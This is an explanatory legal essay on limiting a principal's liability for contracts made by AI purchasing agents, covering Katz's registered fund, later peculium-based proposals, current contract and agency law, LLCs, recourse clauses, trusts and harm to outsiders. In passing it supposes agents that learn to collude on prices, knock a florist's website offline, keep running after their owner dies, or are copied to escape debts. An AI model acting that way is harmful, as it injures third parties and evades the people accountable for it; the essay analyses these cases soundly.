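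The third row assumes that a payment reduces the exposure it was meant to cover. Katz doesn't state this rule, but without it the register would show a fund of $6,000 with $8,000 of claims against it, although nobody had lost anything. The last row depends on the printer confirming. Katz's alternative is to let exposures lapse after a time limit. If that limit were the six years that English law ordinarily allows for contract claims, a printer who forgot to confirm could tie up $1,000 of the fund for that long.

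Katz would update the register when a transaction is completed. But an agent can negotiate with the printer and the label maker at the same time, and both might see the same $7,000 listed as available. The register would need to reserve the money before either of them accepted.

If the printer had considered the original $60,000 order, it would have seen that the fund could cover only a small part of it. This is an improvement on Rome, where a busy bakery might hide a large debt to the master. Earmarking would also end the race to court, because $5,000 would be reserved for the printer from the day of the sale.

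The register reduces the company's privacy, because a competitor who watched the free balance could learn how much the company was buying. It also does not settle when the owner may withdraw money. Katz asked what had stopped a Roman master from taking the fund back between the start of a lawsuit and judgment. The natural rule for his scheme would let the owner withdraw only the free balance, with the institution holding the rest.

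The cap in this example comes largely from the contract. The printer agreed to claim no more than $5,000, and could have done so without a register. The register adds evidence that the $5,000 exists. An insurer's promise adds more protection, because the printer could still collect from the insurer if the food company went bankrupt.

### Later versions of the fund

In his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*, Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, applied the idea to machines that trade and make contracts. His version limits the owner's losses and assures the other party that there is money to meet the agent's obligations. Özbay reports that Pagallo would extend it to harm outside contracts by adding compulsory insurance, so that a victim could claim up to the fund plus the insured sum.

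Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* compares the Roman fund with possible rules for a driverless taxi. He calls the digital version a "chrysalis" institution because it would be useful for supervising robots until they become truly autonomous. He also restores some of the Roman claims that Katz left out. In an example that Özbay repeats, an AI system pays off its owner's $10,000 debt and then becomes insolvent. Someone who dealt with the system should be able to claim that $10,000 from the owner, in addition to claiming against the fund. A rule like this would make the food company pay for the cartons it had used.

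Izumo would also hold an owner liable beyond the fund for instructing the agent to perform a particular act. This rule is easy to apply if the owner tells the agent to order 5,000 cartons from a named printer. If the owner tells it to keep the company supplied with packaging, it is harder to say whether the carton order follows from the instruction or from the agent's own choice. Özbay describes the rule as one under which programming the system or loading data into it can also count as an instruction. Read broadly, that would leave very little under the cap, since everything an agent does depends on some programming. Firms now give agents whole purchasing tasks, so the Roman rules on managers are already needed, although Izumo thought AI systems were not yet advanced enough to require them.

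Cavinato and Casano's 2019 proposal, which Özbay also describes, would give the agent a temporary legal status. The system starts as an ordinary object. When a user activates it and enters it in a state register, it becomes an "e-person" with a fund provided by the user or an insurer. Payments from customers can increase the fund. When the user switches the system off, it becomes an object again. Özbay calls the proposal preliminary, and it leaves open what happens to the e-person's debts at that point. Unless the user had to settle them first, creditors would be left with claims against an object.

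Heine and Quintavalla object to isolating the fund from the other Roman claims. They suggest that lawmakers could choose among all six according to what an AI system does. In their view, the fund suits systems that look for business on their own and may make contracts nobody planned, while full liability suits defined tasks. They take the Roman distinction between a single order and a general appointment to suggest that different sectors could have different rules. If a person and an AI system work so closely together that nobody can tell which caused a breach, they think the owner who benefited should pay, by analogy with the claim for the master's gain.

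Their use of the actio tributoria, the claim to share a slave's trading stock, is more strained. They imagine pricing systems that learn to collude. All the owners who profited would pay into a pool, which a court would divide among the victims. The Roman pool held the stock of one business and was shared among its creditors, whereas this one would collect money from several businesses to compensate for a wrong. The proposal therefore takes little from Rome except the proportional shares.

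Most purchasing agents resemble appointed managers, so a faithful copy of the Roman rules would cap the owner's liability for very few of the contracts that agents make while doing their jobs. Under Katz's proposal, the owner's liability would still be capped in these cases, although a Roman shopkeeper's would not have been.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto suggest that the law could require agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover damage they might cause. The arrangement would be similar to escrow, where a third party holds money until it is due. In Katz's proposal, owners provide the fund in exchange for a privilege they may decline, but here it could be a condition of operating at all. Leibo and colleagues don't work out whether an owner who had met the requirement would owe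 anything more.

Digital Bytes' *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, an undated newsletter article written after Britain's digital property statute of 2025, describes a "modern peculium protocol". The protocol combines a separate wallet with a signed statement of what the agent may do, limits on single and cumulative payments, and insurance priced by the maximum exposure. A human would have to approve any borrowing or pledging of assets. The article credits its diagrams to London Digital Escrow, so its support for the idea may be partly commercial. But it acknowledges that a separate wallet does not settle who is liable, and that claims could extend beyond the fund if they involve fraud, negligence, breach of regulations or a transaction that the principal had expressly authorised.

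| Proposal | Money behind the agent | When the principal might owe more | New legal status for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL (Katz) | Deposit, partly replaced by insurance over time | Fraud, death or injury from dangerous goods, or an unregistered agent | No |
| Pagallo | Fund, plus compulsory insurance for harm outside contracts | Not settled | No |
| Izumo | Fund | The principal gained from the deal or ordered it | No |
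| Cavinato and Casano | Fund from the user or an insurer | Not settled | Yes, while switched on |
| Heine and Quintavalla | Fund for some activities only | Orders, appointments and gains | Left open |
| Leibo and colleagues | Escrow, registered capital or insurance | Not settled | Only if nobody can find an owner |
| Digital Bytes | Separate wallet, plus insurance | Fraud, negligence, breach of regulations or express authorisation | No |

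### Why cap the principal's liability?

The argument for a capped fund has four premises. Agents make contracts that their principals can't foresee. Unlimited liability for those contracts would deter people from delegating useful work. Counterparties will accept a fund in place of full liability if they can check it. And the law can limit liability this way without making the agent a legal person.

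#### Contracts nobody foresaw

Heine and Quintavalla expect unforeseen contracts to become more common as AI systems grow more entrepreneurial. Katz gives the example of an agent that starts overpaying wildly because of a programming error. He asks whether sellers should be able to claim the inflated prices from its principal.

But surprise alone doesn't show that the principal should pay less. The food company chose the agent and decided what it could do, while the printer did neither and could foresee even less. Roman shopkeepers were liable in full for contracts they had never heard of, as long as the manager had acted within the terms of the appointment.

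Unpredictability may be a better reason to restrict the agent. In a working paper, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose restrictions on this basis, with a "traffic light" system that would authorise tasks in stages according to their operational risk. They would also have legislatures list legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI system. Katz would reply that restrictions rebuild the walled garden. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, makes the same complaint about relying on the Roman claim for specific orders, because it would confine agents within clear limits and waste much of their usefulness. This is a good reply for an agent whose job is to find deals that nobody had thought of, but a weak one for an agent that restocks tape.

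#### Whether full liability deters too much

Heine and Quintavalla argue that a cap lets owners experiment with a new technology without fearing immediate bankruptcy. A lawmaker who gives priority to the owner's interests would begin with limited liability and refine it later, while one who gives priority to outsiders' interests would begin with full liability. Roman history doesn't show which is better. Most specialists think the praetor introduced the capped claims last, but Luuk de Ligt has argued that they came before the uncapped ones.

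Sometimes, though, liability should deter a company from using an agent. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the food company $2,000 a year, but each year there is a one in twenty chance that it makes a contract that loses $60,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, so a company that bears all of it should stop using the agent. If liability is capped at $10,000, the company's expected loss falls to $500 a year, so it keeps using the agent. People like the printer bear the other $2,500, and the total expected loss still exceeds the savings.

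If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be only $600, and the agent would be worth using even with full liability. A cautious owner might still refuse, because a single $60,000 loss could ruin a small business. This is the strongest argument for a cap, but ordinary insurance would cover the same risk, and the printer would still be paid. None of these proposals measures how much useful delegation full liability prevents.

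IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, starts from different rules. It uses a hypothetical case to explore liability for negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

#### Whether counterparties would accept it

A counterparty that can already sue for the whole debt would want something in return for agreeing to recover only from a fund. In the example above, printers who understood the risk would raise their prices by about $2,500 a year in total, and the food company would lose its gain from the cap.

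A fund can still be attractive if the full claim is worth little. A printer might prefer $5,000 from a solvent insurer to an unlimited claim against an unknown company abroad. Large buyers with good credit could offer full liability instead, so they would have little reason to register. The scheme might therefore attract mainly owners whose promises are unreliable or whose agents are risky, and an insurer would have to set its fees to reflect that risk.

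The money in an agent's fund could also disappear. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, discusses an objection by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who opposed giving robots legal personality. They feared that people would use robots as liability shields, and that a robot with an empty account would be answerable to nobody. They also pointed out that money can leave an account as easily as it enters. Pagallo replies that registries, insurance and funds modelled on the peculium are attempts to solve this problem, and that experiments can show whether they work. He points to Japan's special zones for testing robots, including one set up at Tsukuba in 2011.

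Katz's register addresses the objection better than a plain bank account, provided the institution refuses to release earmarked money. An experiment could show whether suppliers would trust the register, but the Tsukuba zone doesn't show this because its purpose was to study safety and tax rules for robots.

#### Doing without legal personality

Pagallo separates responsibility in business from legal personhood. Roman slaves could make contracts without being legal persons, and the European Union existed for almost two decades before it had legal personality. Izumo also sees it as an advantage that a robot could have a fund without being a legal person. Under these proposals the money can still belong to the principal, so a law barring AI systems from owning property would not obviously rule out such a fund.

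Leibo and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty, which is that the principal who owns the fund may be impossible to find. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. Other owners might hide behind anonymous companies. In these cases they would make the agent itself the defendant, as maritime law does with ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach, and this does not require the ship to be conscious.

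Katz's register would deal with part of this problem. It would record the owner before the agent began trading, and the insurer could still pay if the owner later died or vanished. The register would not cover an agent that nobody registered, but personhood would not help that agent's creditors much either unless the agent had something to seize. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable. Leibo and colleagues suggest seizing the agent's working capital or its registered right to operate, but an unregistered agent would have only working capital.

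### Where software differs from a slave

The comparison fails for contracts because software, unlike a slave, cannot owe a debt. Deibel explains that a slave's promise created a natural obligation, a real debt that no court would enforce against the slave. The praetor's claims extended that debt to the master. A digital cap would instead reduce what the principal owes on its own contract, which needs a stronger justification.

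A slave also had reasons to look after the fund, such as the prospect of being freed. Deibel cites research suggesting that masters in the early empire freed about one slave in ten every five years, with household slaves more likely to be freed. If that rate stayed constant and applied equally to all slaves, about a third would be free within twenty years. Software has no comparable prospect. Kolt (2026), a law review article on governing AI agents, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

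Supporters of a fund can reply that the incentives affect the people around the agent. The principal loses money when the agent makes a bad contract, and the insurer can charge more or insist on better controls. This should help with small, frequent mistakes but helps less with a disaster. A principal whose liability ends at $10,000 has no financial reason to prevent the next $50,000 of harm, whereas a Roman slave still had something to lose after the master's liability ended.

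Copying creates a problem that Rome never faced. Katz noted in 2008 that software can reproduce. Leibo and colleagues explain that someone could therefore escape an agent's debts by copying it and giving the copy new credentials, much as a dishonest businessman closes an indebted company and opens another in the same premises. Leibo and colleagues would make this harder by tying each agent to a verified operator and to money it would forfeit for misconduct. The companies that supply the underlying AI models could also refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. Katz's register would at least show that the copy had the same owner as the original, unless the owner had formed a new company to hold it.

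Copies of an agent are a problem even when nobody is dishonest, because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer backs a hundred copies of one purchasing agent with $10,000 each and expects two to fail in a year, so it sets aside $20,000. If a flaw in the shared software makes every copy misread the same kind of invoice, the insurer could owe $1 million in a week. A hundred human bakers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. An insurer would therefore want to know how many agents share a model, which Katz's register doesn't record.

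Deibel also asks how an AI system could be a trustee, and whether it would be competent to manage a fund. The first question seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Katz's trust system is a network for checking identities, and his scheme does not require anyone to hold property in trust. The question about competence is fair. A principal can test a particular agent's competence, but a counterparty sees only the size of the fund, which doesn't show how well the agent will spend it.

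### Slavery as a model

Many writers object on moral grounds to using slavery as a legal model for AI. Özbay summarises their view that reviving the category would harm humanity, and that even using the term would be politically and morally troubling. The digital peculium has attracted the same criticism because of its origin. Özbay also finds it ironic to apply the peculium to robots, since "robot" comes from a Czech term that he translates as slave labour.

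Özbay replies that making an AI system accountable through a fund does not mean treating it as a slave. He agrees that Roman slavery has no place in modern law, but thinks lawyers can study its rules one at a time and keep any that solve a present problem. Deibel similarly calls slavery immoral in antiquity and today, when many millions of people still live in it, and says that studying its place in the law does not commit anyone to describing modern technology in terms of slavery.

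A separate fund, a cap on liability and a duty to pay over gains are rules about property and debt, and lawmakers can adopt them without adopting slavery. That is enough to answer the charge that the proposals endorse it. Lawmakers could also drop the Latin name, and Katz's register would work the same way.

The Roman peculium depended on an enslaved person who could judge a customer's honesty, hope for freedom and fear punishment. Proposals that borrow only its legal structure therefore can't cite Rome as evidence that the arrangement works, and that evidence was thin to begin with. Pagallo himself wrote in an early conference abstract that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts usually made it sound. He thought the analogy mainly useful for thinking about responsibility for someone else's behaviour.

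The reply also assumes that nobody is now in the slave's position. Deibel's moral judgment covers the possibility of self-aware AI. If such a system existed, a fund that it managed but could never own would raise the original objection again, whatever the law called it.

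## What present law allows a principal to cap

Katz's registered fund is still a proposal, so a food company that wants a liability cap today has to create one under existing law. Without a cap, the company will usually owe everything its agent promises, because courts and legislatures treat a contract made through software as binding on whoever used the software.

### Why the order belongs to the company

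Attribution is the legal rule that treats an automated system's output as the act of a person or firm. Its main American source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts the act's rule on automated deals, which lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

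The Act's drafters wrote in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when it receives certain inventory information. The order is the computer owner's act, just as if an employee had typed it. The food company's restocking agent is similar, although the computer in the example stays within parameters that somebody set. The drafters foresaw that software might one day learn and write its own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

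The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. The model law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated action (UNCITRAL, 2025). If they don't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to that person even if they did not know about the particular order or the result was surprising.

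The food company therefore could not attribute the carton order to the firm that hosts its agent. The Model Law does not affect any separate claim the company might have against that firm. Attribution only identifies the food company as the buyer, but under ordinary contract law the buyer owes the price.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying their tickets. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The decision is weak authority on purchase orders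 because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, but it suggests that a company would struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its software is responsible for its own statements.

### When the other side should have known

A principal can sometimes escape a contract if the counterparty knew that something had gone wrong. The leading case on trading software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update its systems after changing some passwords. In April 2017, its software wrongly flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay their loans, and bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold them the ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. The traders paid roughly 3,092 bitcoin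 for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the contracts stood. Nobody on either side had known the trades were about to happen, but both sides had chosen to deal through software. Because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, the judges looked at what its programmer had known, from the time of programming until the trades. They asked whether he had set the price of 10 bitcoin with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and to exploit that mistake. They found that he had not. He had wanted the program to keep running when it had no market prices, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

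One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He reasoned that any human trader who saw the prices would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and B2C2 did recognise a problem the next morning. He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades because nobody had yet relied on them to their detriment and no third party had acquired rights.

The buyers' accounts had held too little bitcoin to pay for the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal remarked that the buyers would have had to make up the shortfall if the trades stood. The court was not deciding a claim against them, but its remark suggests that the balance in an account does not limit what its owner owes. The food company could likewise owe more than the $10,000 in its wallet.

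The programmer test does not suit the food company's agent well. Nobody programmed it to order $60,000 worth of cartons, and the same instructions might produce a different order tomorrow. An optional article in the Model Law fits better. It prevents a counterparty from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the counterparty knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Some drafters feared that a special rule would interfere with national law on mistake, so countries may leave the article out.

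The company would probably lose under this article too, because a printer has no reason to be surprised when a food company orders cartons at a normal price. If the agent had agreed to pay ten times the going rate, the printer would have a weaker case. But even then the article would not cap the company's liability, because the printer would lose the right to rely on the order altogether, instead of keeping a claim for the first $10,000.

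### A limit the printer never saw

Suppose the managers had told the agent never to place an order above $10,000. If the agent were a human employee, she could have two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what she reasonably believes the principal wants her to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes she may do for the principal, based on something the principal has said or done. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager and an account with its suppliers will usually have given her apparent authority to buy ordinary supplies. A private limit doesn't protect the company from a supplier who had no reason to know of it.

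In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), an English court went further. The owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy anything for the business except bottled ales and mineral waters. He bought cigars on credit from a seller who had never heard of the owners and thought the manager owned the beerhouse. The manager had no apparent authority, since the owners had represented nothing to the seller, but the court still held the owners liable because managers of such businesses usually had authority to buy cigars. This comes close to the Roman rule that an appointment to a job included whatever the job normally required. The decision has many critics, and the Court of Appeal of British Columbia declined to follow it in 1990.

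The food company can protect itself by telling the printer about the limit before they make the contract. The agent's first message might say that no order above $10,000 binds the company until a named employee confirms it. A notice elsewhere on the company's website would be riskier. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

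If the notice works, the printer has no contract with the company. The printer could normally sue a human employee who had claimed authority she lacked, but it cannot sue the software. If the company learns the facts and uses the cartons anyway, though, a court would probably find that it had ratified the order, and it would owe the full $60,000.

### Whether software can have authority at all

The standard American definition, which Kolt quotes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, describes an agent as someone who "manifests assent or otherwise consents" to act for the principal. Software cannot consent in this sense, so the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, as does the tool theory in the 1999 Act.

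Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal or careless human agents will work on AI, but he thinks agency law helps identify the problems. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which sites the agent may use, when it must ask for approval or whether it may delegate work to another agent. It would therefore give a supplier very little information for checking the agent's authority.

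*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that applying agency law directly is the wrong approach, and that software engineers should use it as a list of harms to prevent. Part of the proposed solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. For example, the printer's ordering interface could refuse any order above a customer's approved limit, so that no $60,000 contract would be formed, which would be better than a lawsuit about authority. But if the interface accepts the order, someone still has to decide who owes what. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's duty of loyalty, and want developers to train AI agents to be loyal.

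The developer may also be a kind of principal. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market agents, and continue to influence them while they supposedly act for the user. Lee argues that agency law lacks the tools to deal with this influence, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it. If the developer had designed the purchasing agent to favour printers who paid the developer a commission, the food company would probably still be the buyer, and would have to seek its money back from the developer.

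The developer, however, may already have a cap, since software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over some period. If the food company pays $50 a month and the contract limits claims to a year's fees, it could recover at most $600 of its $60,000 loss from the developer. The developer can limit its liability this way because the food company accepted its terms, whereas the printer has accepted no such terms from the food company.

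The negligence and strict liability rules in Singapore's discussion paper of May 2026 help determine who should bear a loss, but they don't set the price due under a valid contract.

The choice of theory matters less for the carton order than the literature might suggest, because the company is bound either way. If the agent is a tool, the company is bound because it used the tool, and if the agent resembles an employee, because the printer reasonably relied on its position. The theories could produce different results if an agent instructed to buy packaging leased a warehouse. Apparent authority might fail because the company had never presented the agent as having authority to lease buildings. Under the Model Law, a court would have to decide whether the company was using the system "for that purpose", and the guide's list of factors leaves much open to argument.

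### A company that owns the fund

The food company could form a limited liability company (LLC), put $10,000 into it and have the agent place orders in the LLC's name. The LLC could then own the fund and owe the debt, and its limited liability would cap the printer's claim even if the printer had not agreed to a cap.

The LLC also ring-fences its assets, since the food company's bank can pursue only the food company's interest in the LLC. In some states, though, a court may let a sole owner's creditor take over that interest completely.

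To keep the cap, the agent must order the cartons in the LLC's name, and the LLC must buy them for itself and resell them to the food company. If the agent orders in the food company's name, the food company is the buyer. The food company is also liable if the LLC is only buying on its behalf, even if the printer has never heard of the food company, because agency law generally holds an undisclosed principal to the contracts its agent was authorised to make. The printer may well ask why the LLC is ordering cartons with another company's logo.

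The LLC can pay the printer if the food company buys the cartons from it for $60,000. If the food company instead takes them for nothing and leaves the LLC insolvent, the printer can usually challenge the transfer and recover the cartons' value. Under Roman law, a creditor could get a similar result by suing the master for what he had gained.

An LLC is expensive for a small fund. California charges most LLCs at least $800 a year, which is 8 per cent of a $10,000 fund, and the owner also has to keep separate accounts and records. A firm with fifty agents is unlikely to want a separate company for each. Since 1996, Delaware has let an LLC divide itself into series. The creditors of one series can reach only the assets of that series, if the company keeps separate records and gives public notice. This closely resembles Ulpian's treatment of two shops with separate stock. But not every state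 has such a law, and courts have had few chances to decide what happens when a single series becomes insolvent.

Owners often give up the cap by guaranteeing the LLC's debts. A supplier who sees a new LLC with $10,000 may refuse to give credit unless the food company or its owner guarantees the debt. That supplier can then collect the full amount from the guarantor, while the cap still applies to everyone else.

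A court can also ignore the separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the veil. American courts look at whether the owner mixed its own money with the company's, neglected the company's records or gave it too little capital. Underfunding alone is seldom enough, but it can be decisive alongside other failings. In *Kinney Shoe Corp. v. Polan* (1991), Lincoln Polan had set up a company with no capital and no bank account to sublease a building from Kinney. He paid the first rent from his own pocket, and nobody paid any more. A federal appeals court made him personally liable, even though Kinney could have investigated the company before dealing with it. English courts pierce the veil less readily. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have largely confined it to owners who use a company to evade an existing obligation.

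The food company's LLC would be in a better position than Polan's company if it really held $10,000 and kept its own books. It would be in a weaker position if the agent routinely ordered six times what the LLC could pay for. And if someone at the food company told the printer the LLC could afford the order, knowing it couldn't, the printer could sue for fraud without piercing the LLC's veil.

### Companies run by software

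In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using an LLC to give software something close to legal personality. A person would form an LLC, sign an operating agreement committing the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The program could then in effect own property and make contracts through a company that had no human owner. Some state laws dissolve an LLC after ninety days without a member, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this.

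Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the statutes in a 2018 article for the *Nevada Law Journal*. In the same year, Lynn LoPucki accepted that what he called algorithmic entities were possible, and was alarmed. He thought they would appeal to criminals, since a court cannot imprison a program and might never discover who had launched it.

The food company can remain the LLC's owner, appoint a human manager and let the software choose the purchases. The LLC protects the company even while it is a member, so it doesn't need the disputed part of Bayern's argument. If it withdrew, it would give up the $10,000 and any profits.

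Laws that deny AI personhood, like those in Idaho and Utah, don't obviously affect this arrangement, because the legal person is the LLC. The 2026 Missouri bill, which would bar AI systems from serving as company managers, could affect it. An LLC that named its software as manager would clearly violate that ban. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an LLC whose human manager approved everything the software suggested.

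### A clause that limits the printer to the fund

The food company could remain the buyer and ask the printer to agree to claim only against the $10,000. Property lenders often accept such clauses, which let them take the building but not pursue the borrower for any shortfall. The clause would bind the printer and anyone it transfers the debt to, but not the food company's bank or other outsiders, such as the florist.

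Drafting the clause costs little, although a printer that understands it will charge more. The main difficulty is getting the clause into the contract. In the carton example, the agent accepted the printer's terms, which made the whole bill payable. To prevent this, the company would have to build its agent to refuse every deal without the clause, and it would lose some suppliers.

Courts may also limit the clause's effect. It will not normally protect the company against its own fraud. In England, a business that restricts its liability through its own standard terms may have to show that the restriction is reasonable.

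Badly drafted exceptions are another danger. Loans with this protection usually restore full liability if the borrower does certain things the loan forbids. In *Wells Fargo v. Cherryland Mall* (2011), the owner of a Michigan shopping centre had promised, among other things, to stay solvent. When property values fell and the owner became insolvent, the state's Court of Appeals held its guarantor liable for the entire shortfall, so the protection disappeared in the situation it was meant for. Michigan's legislature overturned the result by statute the following year. A cap on the food company's liability would be equally useless if an exception removed it whenever the agent's fund ran short.

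The parties could instead agree on attribution, as the Model Law allows. A framework contract might provide that an order above $10,000 counts as the company's only after an employee has confirmed it. The printer would then have no contract claim for an unconfirmed $60,000 order, whereas a recourse clause would let it claim up to $10,000. Businesses may eventually have standard wording for automated deals. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted.

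### A trust or an escrow account

A trust can ring-fence the money, which the recourse clause does not do. The food company transfers the $10,000 to a trustee, who owns it but must use it to pay people who have dealt with the agent. If the company cannot take it back, and was solvent when it made the transfer, its other creditors ordinarily cannot reach the money, even though they never agreed to the arrangement.

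Escrow is usually narrower. An independent holder might keep $10,000 for the carton order and release it when the printer delivers. In both cases the food company is still the buyer, so it owes whatever the fund does not cover. To cap its liability as well, the company would need a recourse clause, or a trustee willing to buy the cartons under a contract limited to the trust's assets.

The company has to pay the trustee or escrow agent and leave the money idle. A trust can fail if the company keeps the power to revoke it, because creditors can generally reach whatever their debtor could take back. A court can also undo a transfer the company made when already in financial trouble. Even if the trust is valid, other suppliers may have a claim on the same $10,000 as the printer, unless the trustee has reserved the money for one order.

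### The carton order under each route

The figures below use the same facts as before. If the food company fails, it has $10,000 in the fund and $90,000 of other property, and it owes the bank $140,000. The figures assume that the printer is the agent's only unpaid supplier and that the cartons have no resale value.

| Route | Printer receives if the food company is solvent | Printer receives if it is insolvent | What could change the result |
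|---|---|---|---|
| Company is the buyer, with a private spending limit | $60,000 | $30,000 | The printer knew, or should have known, of the limit |
| Printer had notice that the order needed confirmation | $0 | $0 | The company knowingly used the cartons |
| LLC buys in its own name | $10,000 | $10,000 | A guarantee, veil piercing, or a transfer of the cartons for nothing |
| Clause limits the printer to the fund | $10,000 | $6,667 | The clause is missing, unreasonable or has a broad exception |
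| Trust or escrow, without a clause | $60,000 | $33,684 | The company could revoke the trust, or funded it too late |
| Trust or escrow, with a clause | $10,000 | $10,000 | Any failure of the trust or the clause |

The last row is close to Katz's scheme but has no public register, so the printer would have to ask the trustee how much of the fund was free. Of the three routes that cap the claim at $10,000, only the LLC works without the printer agreeing to a special term. The printer can still protect itself by asking for a guarantee or payment in advance.

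## Harm to people outside the contract

The florist whose website the food company's agent knocked offline may never have heard of the company, and had no chance to ask for a guarantee. Suppose the site failed on the day before Valentine's Day and the florist lost $40,000 in sales. Katz's cap covers contracts, with exceptions for fraud and injuries from dangerous goods. A broader cap that limited all claims to the $10,000 fund would leave the florist to bear at least $30,000 of the loss.

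Hansmann and Kraakman made the same distinction for companies in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). A supplier can look at a company's assets before giving credit, then raise its price or ask for security, so a cap on contract debts lets the two sides divide the risk as they choose. If printers charge more to deal with a capped agent, the food company still pays for the risk. The florist has no price to raise, so it cannot pass its loss back to the company. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore keep limited liability for contracts but make shareholders pay their share of any tort damages the company could not cover. Company law still generally protects shareholders from both kinds of claim.

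### Paying for the wrong or handing over the slave

Roman law had a separate rule for harm outside contracts. If Stichus stole from a neighbour or damaged his property, the neighbour could sue the master, who had to pay the damages or hand Stichus over. Lawyers call this noxal liability, from *noxa*, the Latin word for whatever caused the damage. Justinian's Institutes explain that it would be unjust for slaves' wickedness to cost their masters more than "their own bodies are worth", in Scott's translation.

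Suppose a slave named Stichus would sell for 20 gold coins. If he breaks jars worth 5, his master pays the 5. If he carelessly burns down a granary worth 500, his master hands him over instead of paying, and the granary's owner loses 480. If a slave boy worth 3 burns down the same granary by dropping a lamp, its owner loses 497. A slave's price depended on what buyers would pay for his work and had nothing to do with how much damage he could do.

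Sometimes the victim ended up with more than he had lost. A thief caught in the act owed four times the value of what he had taken, and the victim could reclaim the stolen item too. If Stichus, a slave worth 20, was caught stealing a cup worth 8, the penalty was 32, so his master would probably rather give him up to the victim than pay. The victim would then have both the cup and the slave.

The claim followed the slave, so if the master sold Stichus, the neighbour had to sue the buyer, and if the master freed him, Stichus himself was liable. If Stichus had harmed two people, Ulpian wrote that he went to whichever of them obtained judgment first, and the other could not enforce a later judgment against the master.

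A master who had known about the wrong could lose the option of surrendering the slave. Ulpian held that if a slave killed someone with his master's knowledge, the master was liable in full, as if he had done it himself. Paul added that a master counted as knowing only if he could have prevented the act, which excluded one who watched helplessly from across a river. This was narrower than modern negligence, which also covers harm that a person should have foreseen but didn't.

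Handing over a person to settle a debt was cruel. Justinian's lawyers recognized this when the person was a son or daughter, and wrote in the Institutes that nobody would still tolerate it, but they kept the rule for slaves.

Surrendering software would give a victim much less than surrendering a slave did in Rome. The slave could work for the victim, who became his owner, and the praetor would have him freed if he found the money to cover the loss. The food company rents its agent for $50 a month. It could give the florist the agent's settings and instructions, but the florist could rent the same agent itself, and the company could keep a copy and continue as before. A delivery robot would at least have some resale value.

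The agent's records might be more useful to the florist than the agent itself. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts treat the log of the user's and agent's actions as the main evidence in such cases. A log showing that a manager had ignored three warnings about excessive requests could help the florist win $40,000.

### A fund of 10 and a possible loss of 100

Capping liability at a fund also affects how often strangers suffer harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make them liable for $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

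Suppose an operator has only a fund of 10 at stake, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 100. A limit on how fast the agent sends requests would cost 2 a year and cut the chance to 5 per cent. The limit would prevent an average of 5 a year in harm, more than twice its cost. But it would save the operator only 0.5 a year (5 per cent of 10), so the operator won't install it.

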